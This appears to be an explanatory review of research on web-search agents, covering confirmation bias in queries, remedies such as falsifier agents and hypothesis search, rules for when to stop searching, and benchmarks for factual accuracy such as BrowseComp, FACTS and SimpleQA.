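The two GPT models went wrong when writing their queries. Luna put the suggested name in 79% of its queries, up from 14%, and Sol in 68%, up from 15%. The keyword search then favored documents containing that name. Sol never gave the wrong name after opening the opposing evidence, so it seems to have judged what it read well. Qwen3-Next's searches still returned the opposing evidence in most trials, but the model often didn't open it. Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 usually opened the evidence but then gave the wrong name more often than they did without the guess.

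Some of this may be deference to the user rather than confirmation bias. A correct guess from the user raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points, as expected if agents trust the user. When Xiao and Yu asked agents to state their own hypothesis before searching, they detected a change in accuracy only for GLM-5, which improved by 9.5 points. This is only weak evidence that a model's own guesses are harmless, because a model has no basis for guessing the author of a made-up book.

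The documents are also unusually short, with a median of 17 or 18 words, so a search snippet can show half of one. Embedding search might bring up the opposing documents even when the query names the wrong person. The experiment is good evidence that models fail at different stages, but weak evidence of how often they would do so on the web.

### Asking for evidence against the answer

One possible remedy is to tell the agent to look for opposing evidence. Xiao and Yu tested two instructions on six models, leaving the user's wrong guess in place. The first was to search for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis before answering. The second was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the agent had seen. The table gives changes in percentage points.

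| Model | Search for evidence against: opened it | Search for evidence against: accuracy | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | −12.5 |

Searching for opposing evidence almost restored Sol's accuracy. Reading both sides helped less, perhaps because an agent can't do so if its queries never find a second candidate answer.

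The results for GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 are harder to explain. GLM-5 was already opening the evidence, so the instruction must have changed how it used what it read. Its accuracy also rose by more than the wrong guess had lowered it, which suggests that the instruction does more than offset the guess. MiniMax M2.5 opened more opposing evidence and became less accurate. When an agent already has the right answer, the same instruction leads it to search for evidence against that answer, and a model that weighs evidence poorly may then switch to a wrong one. Xiao and Yu didn't test that explanation, and they describe these trials as exploratory.

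A developer should therefore check accuracy as well as behavior before adopting such an instruction. For MiniMax M2.5, the instruction would have looked successful if measured only by how many opposing documents the agent opened.

### Judging search results without the history

An agent can also stick with a query after it returns poor results. In *From Inertia to Objectivity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test called IBIS of whether an agent opens a page or searches again after seeing search results. They ran queries on Google and kept 245 cases where three people agreed that the results were irrelevant, so the right decision was to search again. Each model judged the same results twice, presented once as the outcome of its own search and once as outside reference material.

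The table gives the share of correct decisions. The last column is for a separate prompt that contains only the task, the query and the results, without the agent's history.

| Model | Own search | Outside material | Separate prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.8% | 81.6% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.1% | 87.4% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 62.4% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 26.1% | 41.2% | 50.6% |
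| GPT-4.1 | 20.4% | 59.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 25.3% | 71.8% |

Every model was more willing to reject search results when it had not run the search itself. Part of the gap arises because models are generally more inclined to open pages after running a search. On 209 further cases where opening a page was right, they did 1 to 12 points better with their own searches. That gain is smaller than the 14 to 39 points they lost on the irrelevant results, so they still made better decisions overall when the search was not their own.

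Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to whether the model owns the query. This is hard to reconcile with the Norwick test, where changing the owner had no detectable effect. The format may explain the difference. Xiao and Yu used the same text summary for both owners and changed only the attribution. IBIS also changed the history from an actual tool call to reference text, and a tool call may prompt a model to take the usual next step and open a page.

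Whichever explanation is right, removing the history can help. Zhang and colleagues' NIS-Agent uses the separate prompt to filter search results. Before it answers, it also breaks its reasoning into steps and checks each one using only the facts that step relies on. With GPT-4o on GAIA, a test of 165 research and tool-use questions, it scored 61.8%, compared with 54.9% for the system it was built on, and used 33% fewer tokens. Its score fell to 59.4% without the filter and to 57.0% without the checks. Those drops amount to four and eight questions, so the contribution of each part is uncertain.

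The filter sometimes rejects a page because the snippet doesn't show the needed fact. In one case, the figure was deep in a company's annual report, but the snippet gave only the report's title and date. The agent can often find the same fact elsewhere.

### Keeping several candidates open

The methods so far test an answer after the agent has settled on it. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to delay that choice. They examined failed runs on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, and traced about 78% of the failures to the early phase when the agent picks a direction. On GAIA the figure was about 6%, so the problem depends heavily on the type of question.

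On BrowseComp, agents that investigated specific candidates but rarely switched direction succeeded 25% of the time, while those that switched often but searched with vague keywords succeeded 26% of the time. Runs that investigated specific candidates and moved between them did best. This is only a correlation, but it fits Wason's finding that people need both a definite idea and a willingness to test it.

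When several directions look plausible, Zhou and colleagues' system, HypoSearch, proposes up to five hypotheses and gives each a separate search with a limited budget. Each search reports the evidence for and against its hypothesis and the conditions it could not check. A model then compares the reports and either answers or proposes better hypotheses. For the Norwick question, one search might follow the organizing committee and another the delegation, so reaching Meridian Analytics first would not end the investigation.

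On a small version of BrowseComp, HypoSearch raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-122B from 46.7% to 60.0%. Running the ordinary agent five times and keeping its most confident answer reached 58.3%. The scores are consistent with a test set of 60 questions, in which case the two methods differ by one question. HypoSearch has a clearer advantage in the number of tool calls. With another model, Kimi-K2.5, it made 132.5 per question, compared with about 205 for five full runs.

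*FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) assigns the testing to separate agents called falsifiers. Each one starts without the main agent's history and looks for evidence against a single candidate answer. It returns a verdict of "reject", "survive" or "uncertain", lists any conditions it could not confirm, and suggests further queries. The main agent drops rejected candidates and searches for the unconfirmed conditions. In training, a model also scores individual actions, so disproving an unsupported guess can earn a reward even if the final answer is wrong. Dou and colleagues report gains on five test sets over the underlying model and over versions of the system with parts removed.

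### Checking which documents the agent read

Some research questions, such as whether a treatment works, have no single answer to test. On these questions, a report can cite every source correctly and still mislead because the agent read mostly one side of the evidence. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to estimate how much the documents an agent read differ from the full set it could have read.

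They score each document from −1 (opposes the claim) to +1 (supports it) and aim to estimate the average over all N documents. Suppose two documents support the claim (+1) and two oppose it (−1), so the true average is 0. The supporting documents rank first, and an agent that reads one document picks each of them with probability 0.4 and each opposing one with probability 0.1. The expected score of the document it reads is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, which wrongly suggests strong support.

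The correction gives more weight to documents that the agent was unlikely to pick. If Y is the score of the document read and p the probability of picking it, the simplest estimate is

Y / (N·p)

This gives 1 / (4 × 0.4) = 0.625 for a supporting document and −1 / (4 × 0.1) = −2.5 for an opposing one. The average is now 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0, as it should be. However, each estimate is far off, and −2.5 isn't a possible score. The full method, CESS, therefore starts from a model's predicted scores for all the documents, corrects the predictions using the documents that were read, and limits the size of the correction. It also adjusts for the chance that the search stopped early.

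Xiao and colleagues tested CESS on 200 medical review questions, where it reduced the average error by 9.2% compared with averaging the documents read. On 36 tasks with a public deep research agent, the error fell by 60.1%, from 0.573 to 0.229. Most of that larger reduction came from the predictions, which had an error of 0.240 without using anything the agent read.

CESS needs a fixed set of documents and a record of how likely the agent was to pick each one, which an ordinary web search doesn't provide. It also estimates what the documents say on average, and the documents may be wrong. Xiao and colleagues instead measured how much result order affects an agent by running the same task twice, once with supporting documents first and once with opposing documents first. A developer can do this without CESS. With the public agent, both runs in a pair began with the same query, but by the fourth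 search the queries differed in 63.9% of the pairs.

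## Deciding when to stop searching

An agent can stop searching too early or too late. If it ends the Norwick search after reading Dagny Hollman's biography, it has to guess the name of her organization. Any search it runs after finding the founding record of Cobalt Laboratories is unnecessary, and can return another document about Meridian Analytics or Solstice Foundry that leads the agent to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

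Many agents have no explicit rule for when to stop searching. Search-R1's prompt, reprinted in *Am I on the Right Track?* by Tian, Fang and colleagues, lets the model search any number of times and answer once it needs no more outside knowledge. Search-R1's training doesn't directly discourage unnecessary searches either, because the reward doesn't penalize them.

### Searching after it stops helping

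*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, examines models that stop searching too late. It defines a model as over-searching when the share of correct responses has stopped rising, or barely rises, while the cost keeps growing. A response is correct if it answers an answerable question correctly or abstains on an unanswerable one. The definition applies to averages over many questions, because a model can switch between right and wrong answers several times during one search.

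The OverSearchQA test set has 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Each unanswerable question has an answerable counterpart of similar length and topic. Nine models answered every question twice, once from memory and once with up to ten Wikipedia searches. The arrows show the average change from no search to search.

| Why there is no answer | Example | Right answers to the answerable counterparts | Correct abstentions |
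|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows yet | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | 40.7% → 60.2% | 65.0% → 60.4% |
| False assumption | How many eggs do tigers lay? | 50.8% → 65.3% | 69.6% → 60.7% |
| Missing detail | What is the capital of Georgia? | 73.8% → 80.6% | 27.7% → 22.0% |
| All questions | | 55.5% → 68.8% | 54.7% → 47.7% |

Search raised answer accuracy by 13.3 points and lowered correct abstention by 7.0 points. The paper's summary reports these as relative changes of 24.0% and 12.8%. More than half of the average drop in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B. The other eight models dropped by about 2.5 points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, abstained slightly more often with search.

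That comparison shows the effect of having a search tool at all. To see the effect of additional searches, Xie and colleagues varied how many OpenAI's o4-mini could make:

| Searches allowed | Correct responses | Cost per correct response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 9 | 60.8% | 7,490 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

Most of the gain came from the first search, and accuracy was highest with a limit of three. Correct abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3% across the full range of limits. But raising the limit beyond three changed overall accuracy by less than a point, so the results are stronger evidence that further searching didn't help than that it did harm. The token figures also call for caution. In the main experiment, which allowed up to ten searches, the figure for o4-mini was only 1,020 tokens, so something besides the limit seems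 to have differed between the two experiments.

Unanswerable questions lead models to over-search because documents mostly record what people know. Only 13% to 22% of the documents that models retrieved for these questions indicated that there was no answer. Models correctly abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the retrieved documents indicated this, but only 16% to 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support an answer. Some of that difference may be because questions with obvious warnings are easier to recognize as unanswerable. When Xie and colleagues added ten documents per question indicating that it had no answer, correct abstention rose by only 3.6 percentage points, perhaps because the search seldom ranked those documents highly.

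### The price of one more correct response

The cost figures above use a measure called tokens per correctness (TPC), which divides the total cost of a set of questions by the number of correct responses:

TPC = sum of (g + 0.25x + 500s) / number of correct responses

For each question, g is the number of tokens the model generates, x the number it reads, and s the number of searches. Here is an invented case with 100 questions:

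| | One search | Five searches |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated per question | 300 | 800 |
| Tokens read per question | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Cost per question | 300 + 500 + 500 = 1,300 | 800 + 2,000 + 2,500 = 5,300 |
| Correct responses | 70 | 74 |
| TPC | 130,000 / 70 = 1,857 | 530,000 / 74 = 7,162 |

TPC is an average, so it doesn't show how many tokens the last few correct responses took. The four extra searches per question add 400,000 tokens in total and produce four more correct responses, or 100,000 extra tokens for each one.

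Xie and colleagues based their weights on a price of $0.60 per million generated tokens, at which 100,000 tokens cost six cents. A doctor would gladly pay that for a correct answer, but the operator of a free trivia app might not. Xie and colleagues accept that no single threshold suits every use.

The weight for searches also looks too low. The paper quotes a price of $5 per 1,000 searches. That is half a cent per search, which would buy about 8,300 generated tokens rather than the 500 used as the weight. At that price, each extra correct response in the example costs 53 cents, nearly all of it for searches. An organization that searches its own documents may pay much less. TPC also treats a made-up answer and an unnecessary abstention as equally bad, so it can't show whether a stopping rule reduces hallucination.

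To estimate unnecessary searching more directly, Xie and colleagues took questions that six models had answered correctly, stopped the search process at every possible point, and made the model answer. The models had averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of 70.5%, or about one unnecessary search for every four questions. In this estimate, lucky guesses also count as proof that a model could have stopped.

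### Recognizing useless results but searching on

A poor source makes over-searching worse. When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages, TPC rose to 3.6 times its earlier level on average, although the share of correct answers fell by only 1.3 points. The models may have failed to detect that the results were poor, or detected it and kept searching.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, separated these explanations. They gave agents HotpotQA questions, each with its own collection of ten paragraphs, and allowed eight actions per question, including the final answer. To make the source fail, they replaced its results with paragraphs from other questions. The source never worked in some conditions, recovered after one to three failures in others, and broke down partway through in one. A good agent therefore had to keep searching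 after a few bad results but eventually stop if they continued.

After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful or useless. They left this exchange out of the original conversation, so it couldn't affect the search. Every model whose judgments they recorded labeled a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. When a needed paragraph first appeared, Qwen2.5-7B labeled it useful 57% of the time, compared with 77% to 98% for the other models.

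The agents rarely acted on these judgments. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B answered on only 1 of 292 questions, and the larger Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. On the rest, they kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered on 1 of 284, but when the researchers made it answer at that point, it was right on 114, so it could often have answered from memory instead of searching.

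Because unrelated paragraphs are easy to dismiss, Zhang and colleagues also tested paragraphs that covered similar subjects but lacked the needed facts. Four open models still rated 84% to 97% of these results useless, and they answered 2% to 23% of the questions after five such results.

The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a similar loss in a test that removed every document supporting the answer from the search index. MiniMax M2.5 then answered 8.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.5% with no search tool.

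### Telling evidence from elapsed time

Suppose an agent does stop after five useless results. It may have responded to the results, or it may always stop after five searches. When a source fails from the start, the two policies look identical. Zhang and colleagues tell them apart by comparing histories of the same length:

| First five results, as the agent judged them | Agent that counts useless results in a row | Agent that counts searches |
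|---|---|---|
| Useless, useless, useless, useless, useless | Answers | Answers |
| Useless, useful, useless, useless, useless | Keeps searching | Answers |

Their measure, the time-matched contrast, is

Δ = P(answer | every result so far was useless) − P(answer | the latest was useless, but an earlier one was useful)

with both probabilities taken at the same step and the differences averaged over decisions after three to six results. Δ is positive for an agent that stops because useless results have piled up and zero for one that stops at a fixed time. It is negative for an agent that answers more readily once it has found something useful.

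| Model | No help | Told its budget | Told a stopping rule | Software enforces the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.31 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.33 |

An agent with useful evidence has a good reason to answer, so a negative Δ isn't necessarily a mistake. A separate analysis therefore estimated the effect of each additional useless result while accounting for earlier useful ones. For the three smaller models without help, another useless result made answering one to two percentage points less likely.

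The agents answered more often when they knew their budget. The researchers told them that they had eight actions and that an unanswered question would count as wrong, and a counter showed how many actions remained. But the agents were responding to the deadline, and on a failing source, the three smaller models gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last action. When the researchers doubled the budget, Qwen3-8B's typical answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The model made 12.0 searches and lookups per question instead of 5.8, but its success rate fell slightly, from 20.3% to 18.3%.

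Telling the models in the prompt to "stop after five useless results in a row" worked only partly, and only for two of the four models in the table. Showing the three smaller models a running count of the results they had judged useless didn't make them follow the rule either.

### Making the agent stop

The remaining option was to take the decision away from the agent. In the enforced version, the software around the model counts the searches judged useless. After five in a row, it removes the search tools and prompts the model to answer. The positive Δ in the table's last column follows from this design, so the tests are whether the agents succeed more often and whether the stopping point depends on the budget. With a doubled budget, Llama-3.1-8B and both Qwen3 models still typically answered at the sixth action.

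With the enforced rule, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate on a source that never worked rose from 0% to 38%. Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 40% to 51% on a smaller set of 100 questions. Averaged over all six conditions, Haiku's rate rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. Sonnet's rose from 63.2% to 65.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Sonnet had less room to improve because it was the only model that already stopped partly in response to the evidence, but it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the rule took effect.

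These gains depend on how the test scores answers. A wrong answer scores no lower than no answer, so guessing never lowers the score. When the rule was applied to Haiku, 114 of its 284 responses were right. The other 170 were wrong, and nearly all of those questions would otherwise have gone unanswered. In a medical or legal setting, the extra wrong answers could do more harm than the extra right ones do good. The scoring also explains how a cruder method could do better. Telling Haiku its budget and a price per search made it answer almost every question regardless of the evidence, and its success rate was 5.3 points higher than under the enforced rule.

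How many useless results should it take? Suppose a source has probability π of having failed for good, and a working source returns a useless result with probability u. After n useless results in a row, the probability that the source has failed is

π / (π + (1 − π)uⁿ)

With invented values of π = 0.1 and u = 0.5, this is 18% after one useless result, 47% after three and 78% after five. But the formula assumes that each search is a separate test of the source. Five rewordings of one query may return nearly the same documents and so provide little more evidence than a single search. An agent should therefore try a different kind of query before it gives up.

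Zhang and colleagues chose a limit of five by trying different limits on practice questions. In their main test, no source took more than three failures to recover. When they made sources recover only after five failures, the rule stopped searching just before the sources recovered, which lowered Qwen3-8B's success rate by 21.3 points. The right limit for a real search engine would depend on how often it fails and for how long.

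The rule doesn't need much extra compute. Asking for a judgment after every result adds three to five short model calls per question. For three of the four open models, a keyword search of the agent's written reasoning for phrases like "this result is not relevant" worked about as well. It failed for the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, which seldom wrote such judgments down.

### Answering too early

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, found the opposite problem. Their benchmark, SeekBench, evaluates an agent's individual steps as well as its answer. They ran six versions of Qwen2.5-7B as agents on seven question sets. Four of the six had learned to search through reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1-mini labeled the 28,493 resulting trajectories, counting evidence as good if a search result was both clear and sufficient.

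| Agent | Answered without ever finding good evidence | Found good evidence but gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no search training | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Trained agents together | 35.3% | 8.5% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% |

Training reduced early answers but didn't eliminate them, and Search-R1 became the most cautious. Trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence, but only 8.4% of the time when they answered early, without any. Shao and colleagues had removed questions that the agents could answer without searching, so memory was less useful in this test than it would normally be.

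An appendix on the timing of answers reports that trained agents answered before reaching sufficient evidence in 76.5% of trajectories, compared with 35.3% in the table. The two figures should match, because an answer ends the search and an agent that answers before finding sufficient evidence never finds it. The paper doesn't explain the gap. The lower figure is safer to use because it is clearly defined and broken down by agent.

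Both figures also depend on labels from GPT-4.1-mini, which judged each search result against the query that produced it. These labels can be wrong. A search for the curator of the Norwick Trials could count as sufficient once it returned Hollman's name, even though the user's question was still unanswered. Two results that together answer a question might each count as insufficient.

It can be just as hard to tell whether a search was unnecessary. A ReSearch agent was asked who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5. It found that Jack Dee had won the first series in 2001, then searched again to check which series the question meant. The agent had reason to check, because Channel 5 didn't take over the program until 2011, but Shao and colleagues treat that search as unnecessary. The agent's final answer, Jack Dee, looks wrong even though the benchmark accepts it.

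### How both findings can be true

The two studies measure agents at different moments. Zhang and colleagues measure what an agent does after five useless results in a row, by which time any agent inclined to answer early has already done so. Qwen2.5-7B, the model behind all the SeekBench agents, answers too early on some questions and too late on others. With a search source that never worked, it answered 156 of 300 questions, typically at its second action, after a single search. It reached five useless results in a row on only 122 questions, and then answered just 3 of them.

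Search-R1 also makes both mistakes, stopping too early and searching too long. On the failing source, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until its budget ran out on 45%. Turning on written reasoning can replace one error with the other. With it on, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of the questions on the failing source, up from 11%. But when a source would have recovered after two failures, it answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result. In each case, the agent's decision to stop seems to depend too little on what it has found.

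Larger models can also stop searching too early. In *DOGBENCH*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on writing software documentation. In 33.1% of 1,267 submissions, the agent stopped before finding decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption. Writing documentation is quite different from answering questions, so the rate may not carry over.

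An agent can answer too early or search too long, so it may need protection against both errors. Zhang and colleagues found that telling Qwen2.5-7B its budget discouraged early answers, while the enforced rule ended hopeless searches. The model's average success rate was 19.2% with neither measure, 23.7% with the rule alone, 32.8% with the stated budget alone and 37.5% with both. The other three open models gained little from the combination because answering too early was less of a problem for them.

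A developer must also decide what the agent may do after it stops. The enforced rule requires an answer, but a gap judge can let the agent abstain and name the missing fact. Even a simple instruction helps. When Xie and colleagues told six models that they could abstain if a question had no answer, correct abstention rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, while correct answers fell only from 71.4% to 69.9%. TPC fell by about a quarter, so each correct response also took less computation.

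## Choosing benchmarks and metrics for factual accuracy

No single test covers everything a developer needs to know about a search agent's factual accuracy. An agent that finds obscure web pages may still misstate what they contain, and one that answers simple factual questions correctly may fail when a question requires it to combine several facts.

| What you want to know | Test | Main weakness |
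|---|---|---|
| Can it connect facts from several documents? | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue | Models already know many of the answers |
| Does it get short facts right? | SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified | Too easy for a model that can search |
| Is it better at searching, remembering or sticking to a document? | FACTS | Each part uses different questions |
| Can it find obscure facts on the live web? | BrowseComp | Memory, leaks and the search engine all affect the score |
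| How much is due to the retriever and how much to the agent? | BrowseComp-Plus | The document collection is small |
| Are the claims in a long answer true? | Claim-level scoring | The judge makes mistakes |

### Wrong answers and abstentions

Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, which treats an abstention the same as a wrong answer. As an invented example, suppose two systems answer the same 100 questions:

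| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| System B | 74 | 26 | 0 |

B wins on accuracy but makes 2.6 times as many false statements. A score can account for this by subtracting a penalty, λ, for each wrong answer:

score = right answers − λ × wrong answers

| Penalty λ | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 74 |
| 0.25 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| 1 | 60 | 48 |
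| 3 | 40 | −4 |

Any penalty above 0.25 puts A ahead. The penalty also determines how confident a system should be before it answers. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − λ(1 − p) points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

That threshold is 20% for λ = 0.25, 50% for λ = 1 and 90% for λ = 9. If B is A with abstention turned off, it correctly answered four of the 20 questions that A skipped, or 20%, which is why the two systems tie at λ = 0.25.

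SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, also reports a score that doesn't require choosing a penalty. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on the questions the system attempted. A gets 70% and 87.5%, for a score of 77.8. B gets 74% on both, for a score of 74.0, so A again scores higher.

Real models can differ in the same way. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about images. An accurate answer had to include the essential facts and contradict nothing in the reference facts, the image or common knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-5 on accuracy, 46.9% to 44.1%, but 41.2% of its answers contained such a contradiction, compared with 35.3% of GPT-5's.

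None of these scores measures whether an abstention was justified. Measuring this requires questions known to have no answer in the available sources, such as those in OverSearchQA and DeclineCraft.

### Multi-hop questions

HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue all draw on Wikipedia, but their developers built them differently. For HotpotQA, crowd workers wrote questions about Wikipedia articles. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) explains that each question comes with ten paragraphs, two needed to answer it and eight distractors. "Bridge" questions follow a chain, such as from a film to its director to the director's birthplace. "Comparison" questions ask, for example, which of two films came out first.

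2WikiMultiHopQA uses the same ten-paragraph format, with two or four of the paragraphs needed to answer each question, but it builds its questions from facts in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. MuSiQue joins single-fact questions into chains.

According to *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), nearly 61% of HotpotQA questions can be answered with a single step of reasoning. For instance, if only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with a question mentions a director's birthplace, a model can give that city without working out who directed the film. *Leveraging Spreading Activation for Improved Document Retrieval in Knowledge-Graph-Based RAG Systems* (2025) leaves HotpotQA out of its tests because of these shortcuts. MuSiQue has fewer of them because its developers enforced connected reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before.

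Two HotpotQA scores may also come from very different search tasks. Some studies provide only each question's ten paragraphs. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* pools the paragraphs of 500 questions, which gives at most 5,000 to search. Other studies search all of Wikipedia. Comparing scores therefore requires checking each paper's retrieval setup as well as which benchmark it used.

The larger problem is that language models train on Wikipedia, so a correct answer may come from memory rather than from the search. A developer can check for this by running the same model without search, or can remove the questions it already answers correctly, as Shao and colleagues did for SeekBench. Fictional documents like the Norwick collection avoid the problem, but they are less realistic.

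Strong agents now do well on these tests. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, averaged 83.0% on a group of multi-hop sets by searching the raw text with ordinary command-line tools. The sets are still useful for comparing methods on small models, but less useful for distinguishing the best agents.

### Short facts and the FACTS suite

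OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) contains questions that each have one short answer, which shouldn't change over time. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking scored 95.1% on it with web search, and that about 3% of the reference answers are probably wrong. A perfect system would therefore score around 97%, which leaves almost no room to measure better searching. SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions that Google researchers selected and cleaned, fixes many of the bad labels, but the facts are no harder to look up. Both sets are more informative when models answer without search, because they then test what a model remembers and whether it abstains when it doesn't know.

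Google's FACTS suite scores four skills separately, covering images, memory, search and grounding. Grounding here means writing a long answer that a supplied document supports. The table shows accuracy on three of the four parts for some of the models in Cheng and colleagues' paper.

| Model | Memory | Search | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
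| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 29.0% | 74.5% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's memory score was less than half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but its search score was more than ten points higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest search score in this table and the highest grounding score. Averaging all four parts into the overall FACTS score hides these differences, so a developer of a search agent should look at the search and grounding scores separately. The gap between a model's memory and search scores doesn't measure how much search helped, because the two parts use different questions.

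Kaggle, Google's data science platform, runs the tests and keeps some of the questions private, which makes it harder to train on the answers. The scores date from December 2025, and all the models in the table now have successors.

### BrowseComp and the live web

OpenAI's BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. A typical question describes a person, event or institution through several obscure clues and asks for a name. In a test reported in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), human annotators solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried, although they had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

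The best agents now score about 90%. Steel.dev, a company that makes browser tools for agents, compiles published results. In autumn 2026 it listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2%. But it also cited a table of single-agent scores, with Sol at 90.4% and Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%. LLM Reference, another compilation, separates single-agent from multi-agent results and lists the open model Ornith-1.5-397B at 86.6%.

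These scores measure a whole setup, including the search engine, the number of searches and the number of agents working together. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, tested four models with four search providers and different limits on searching. Its best result in August 2026 was 89.0%, for Claude Opus 5 using Perplexity's search with up to 25 turns. The 95% confidence interval was 86.2% to 91.3%, so a difference of a point or two between leading systems may be due to chance.

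### Separating the retriever from the agent

On the live web, a developer can't easily tell whether an agent failed because it searched badly or because the search engine missed the right page. The web also changes, so nobody can repeat a test exactly. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by giving every agent the same fixed collection of documents.

They built it in three steps:

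1. They gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer, and had it search the web for pages supporting every clue. Failed searches and pages that wouldn't download reduced the 1,266 questions to 1,005.
2. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and looking for missing pages. They kept 830 questions.
3. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries. Chen and colleagues ran these on Google and added the results as distractors.

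The final collection has 100,195 documents. On average, each question has 6.1 documents with evidence needed to answer it, 2.9 of which contain the answer itself. The distractors cover related subjects but were not written to state false answers, unlike the documents planted in *DRNoise*.

With the documents fixed, a developer can change the retriever and keep the agent, or the reverse. These are some of the accuracy results from 2025:

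| Agent | Keyword search (BM25) | Embedding search (Qwen3, 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% |
| Search-R1, 32B | 3.9% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |

A stronger retriever raised GPT-5's accuracy by 14.2 points and slightly reduced its searches per question, from 23.2 to 21.7. But GPT-5 with the weaker retriever beat GPT-4.1 with the stronger one by more than 20 points, so the agent mattered more in that comparison.

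Chen and colleagues also gave two models all the evidence directly, without a search. GPT-4.1 then answered 93.5% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-32B answered 83.3%. Qwen3-32B can therefore use evidence it is given. Its main problem was searching, since it averaged fewer than one search per question.

The benchmark also measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy. With embedding search, the average gap was 9.1 percentage points for GPT-5 and 54.7 for GPT-4.1. A developer could make GPT-5 abstain below a chosen confidence level, but the same rule would work poorly for GPT-4.1, whose stated confidence is a poor indicator of whether it is right.

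The models also rank differently when scored on citations. With embedding search, an average of 91.8% of o3's citations were to documents that annotators had marked as evidence, compared with 83.4% of GPT-5's, although GPT-5 answered more questions correctly. This measure counts any citation of a relevant document, even if the document doesn't support the exact claim.

### The software around the model

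Even when the documents and the retriever are held constant, the software that connects them to the agent can affect accuracy. Chen and colleagues initially showed agents only the first 512 tokens of each result. When they let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. Li and colleagues replaced embedding search with command-line tools, which raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 69.0% to 80.0%, and the cost of the full test fell from $1,440 to $1,016.

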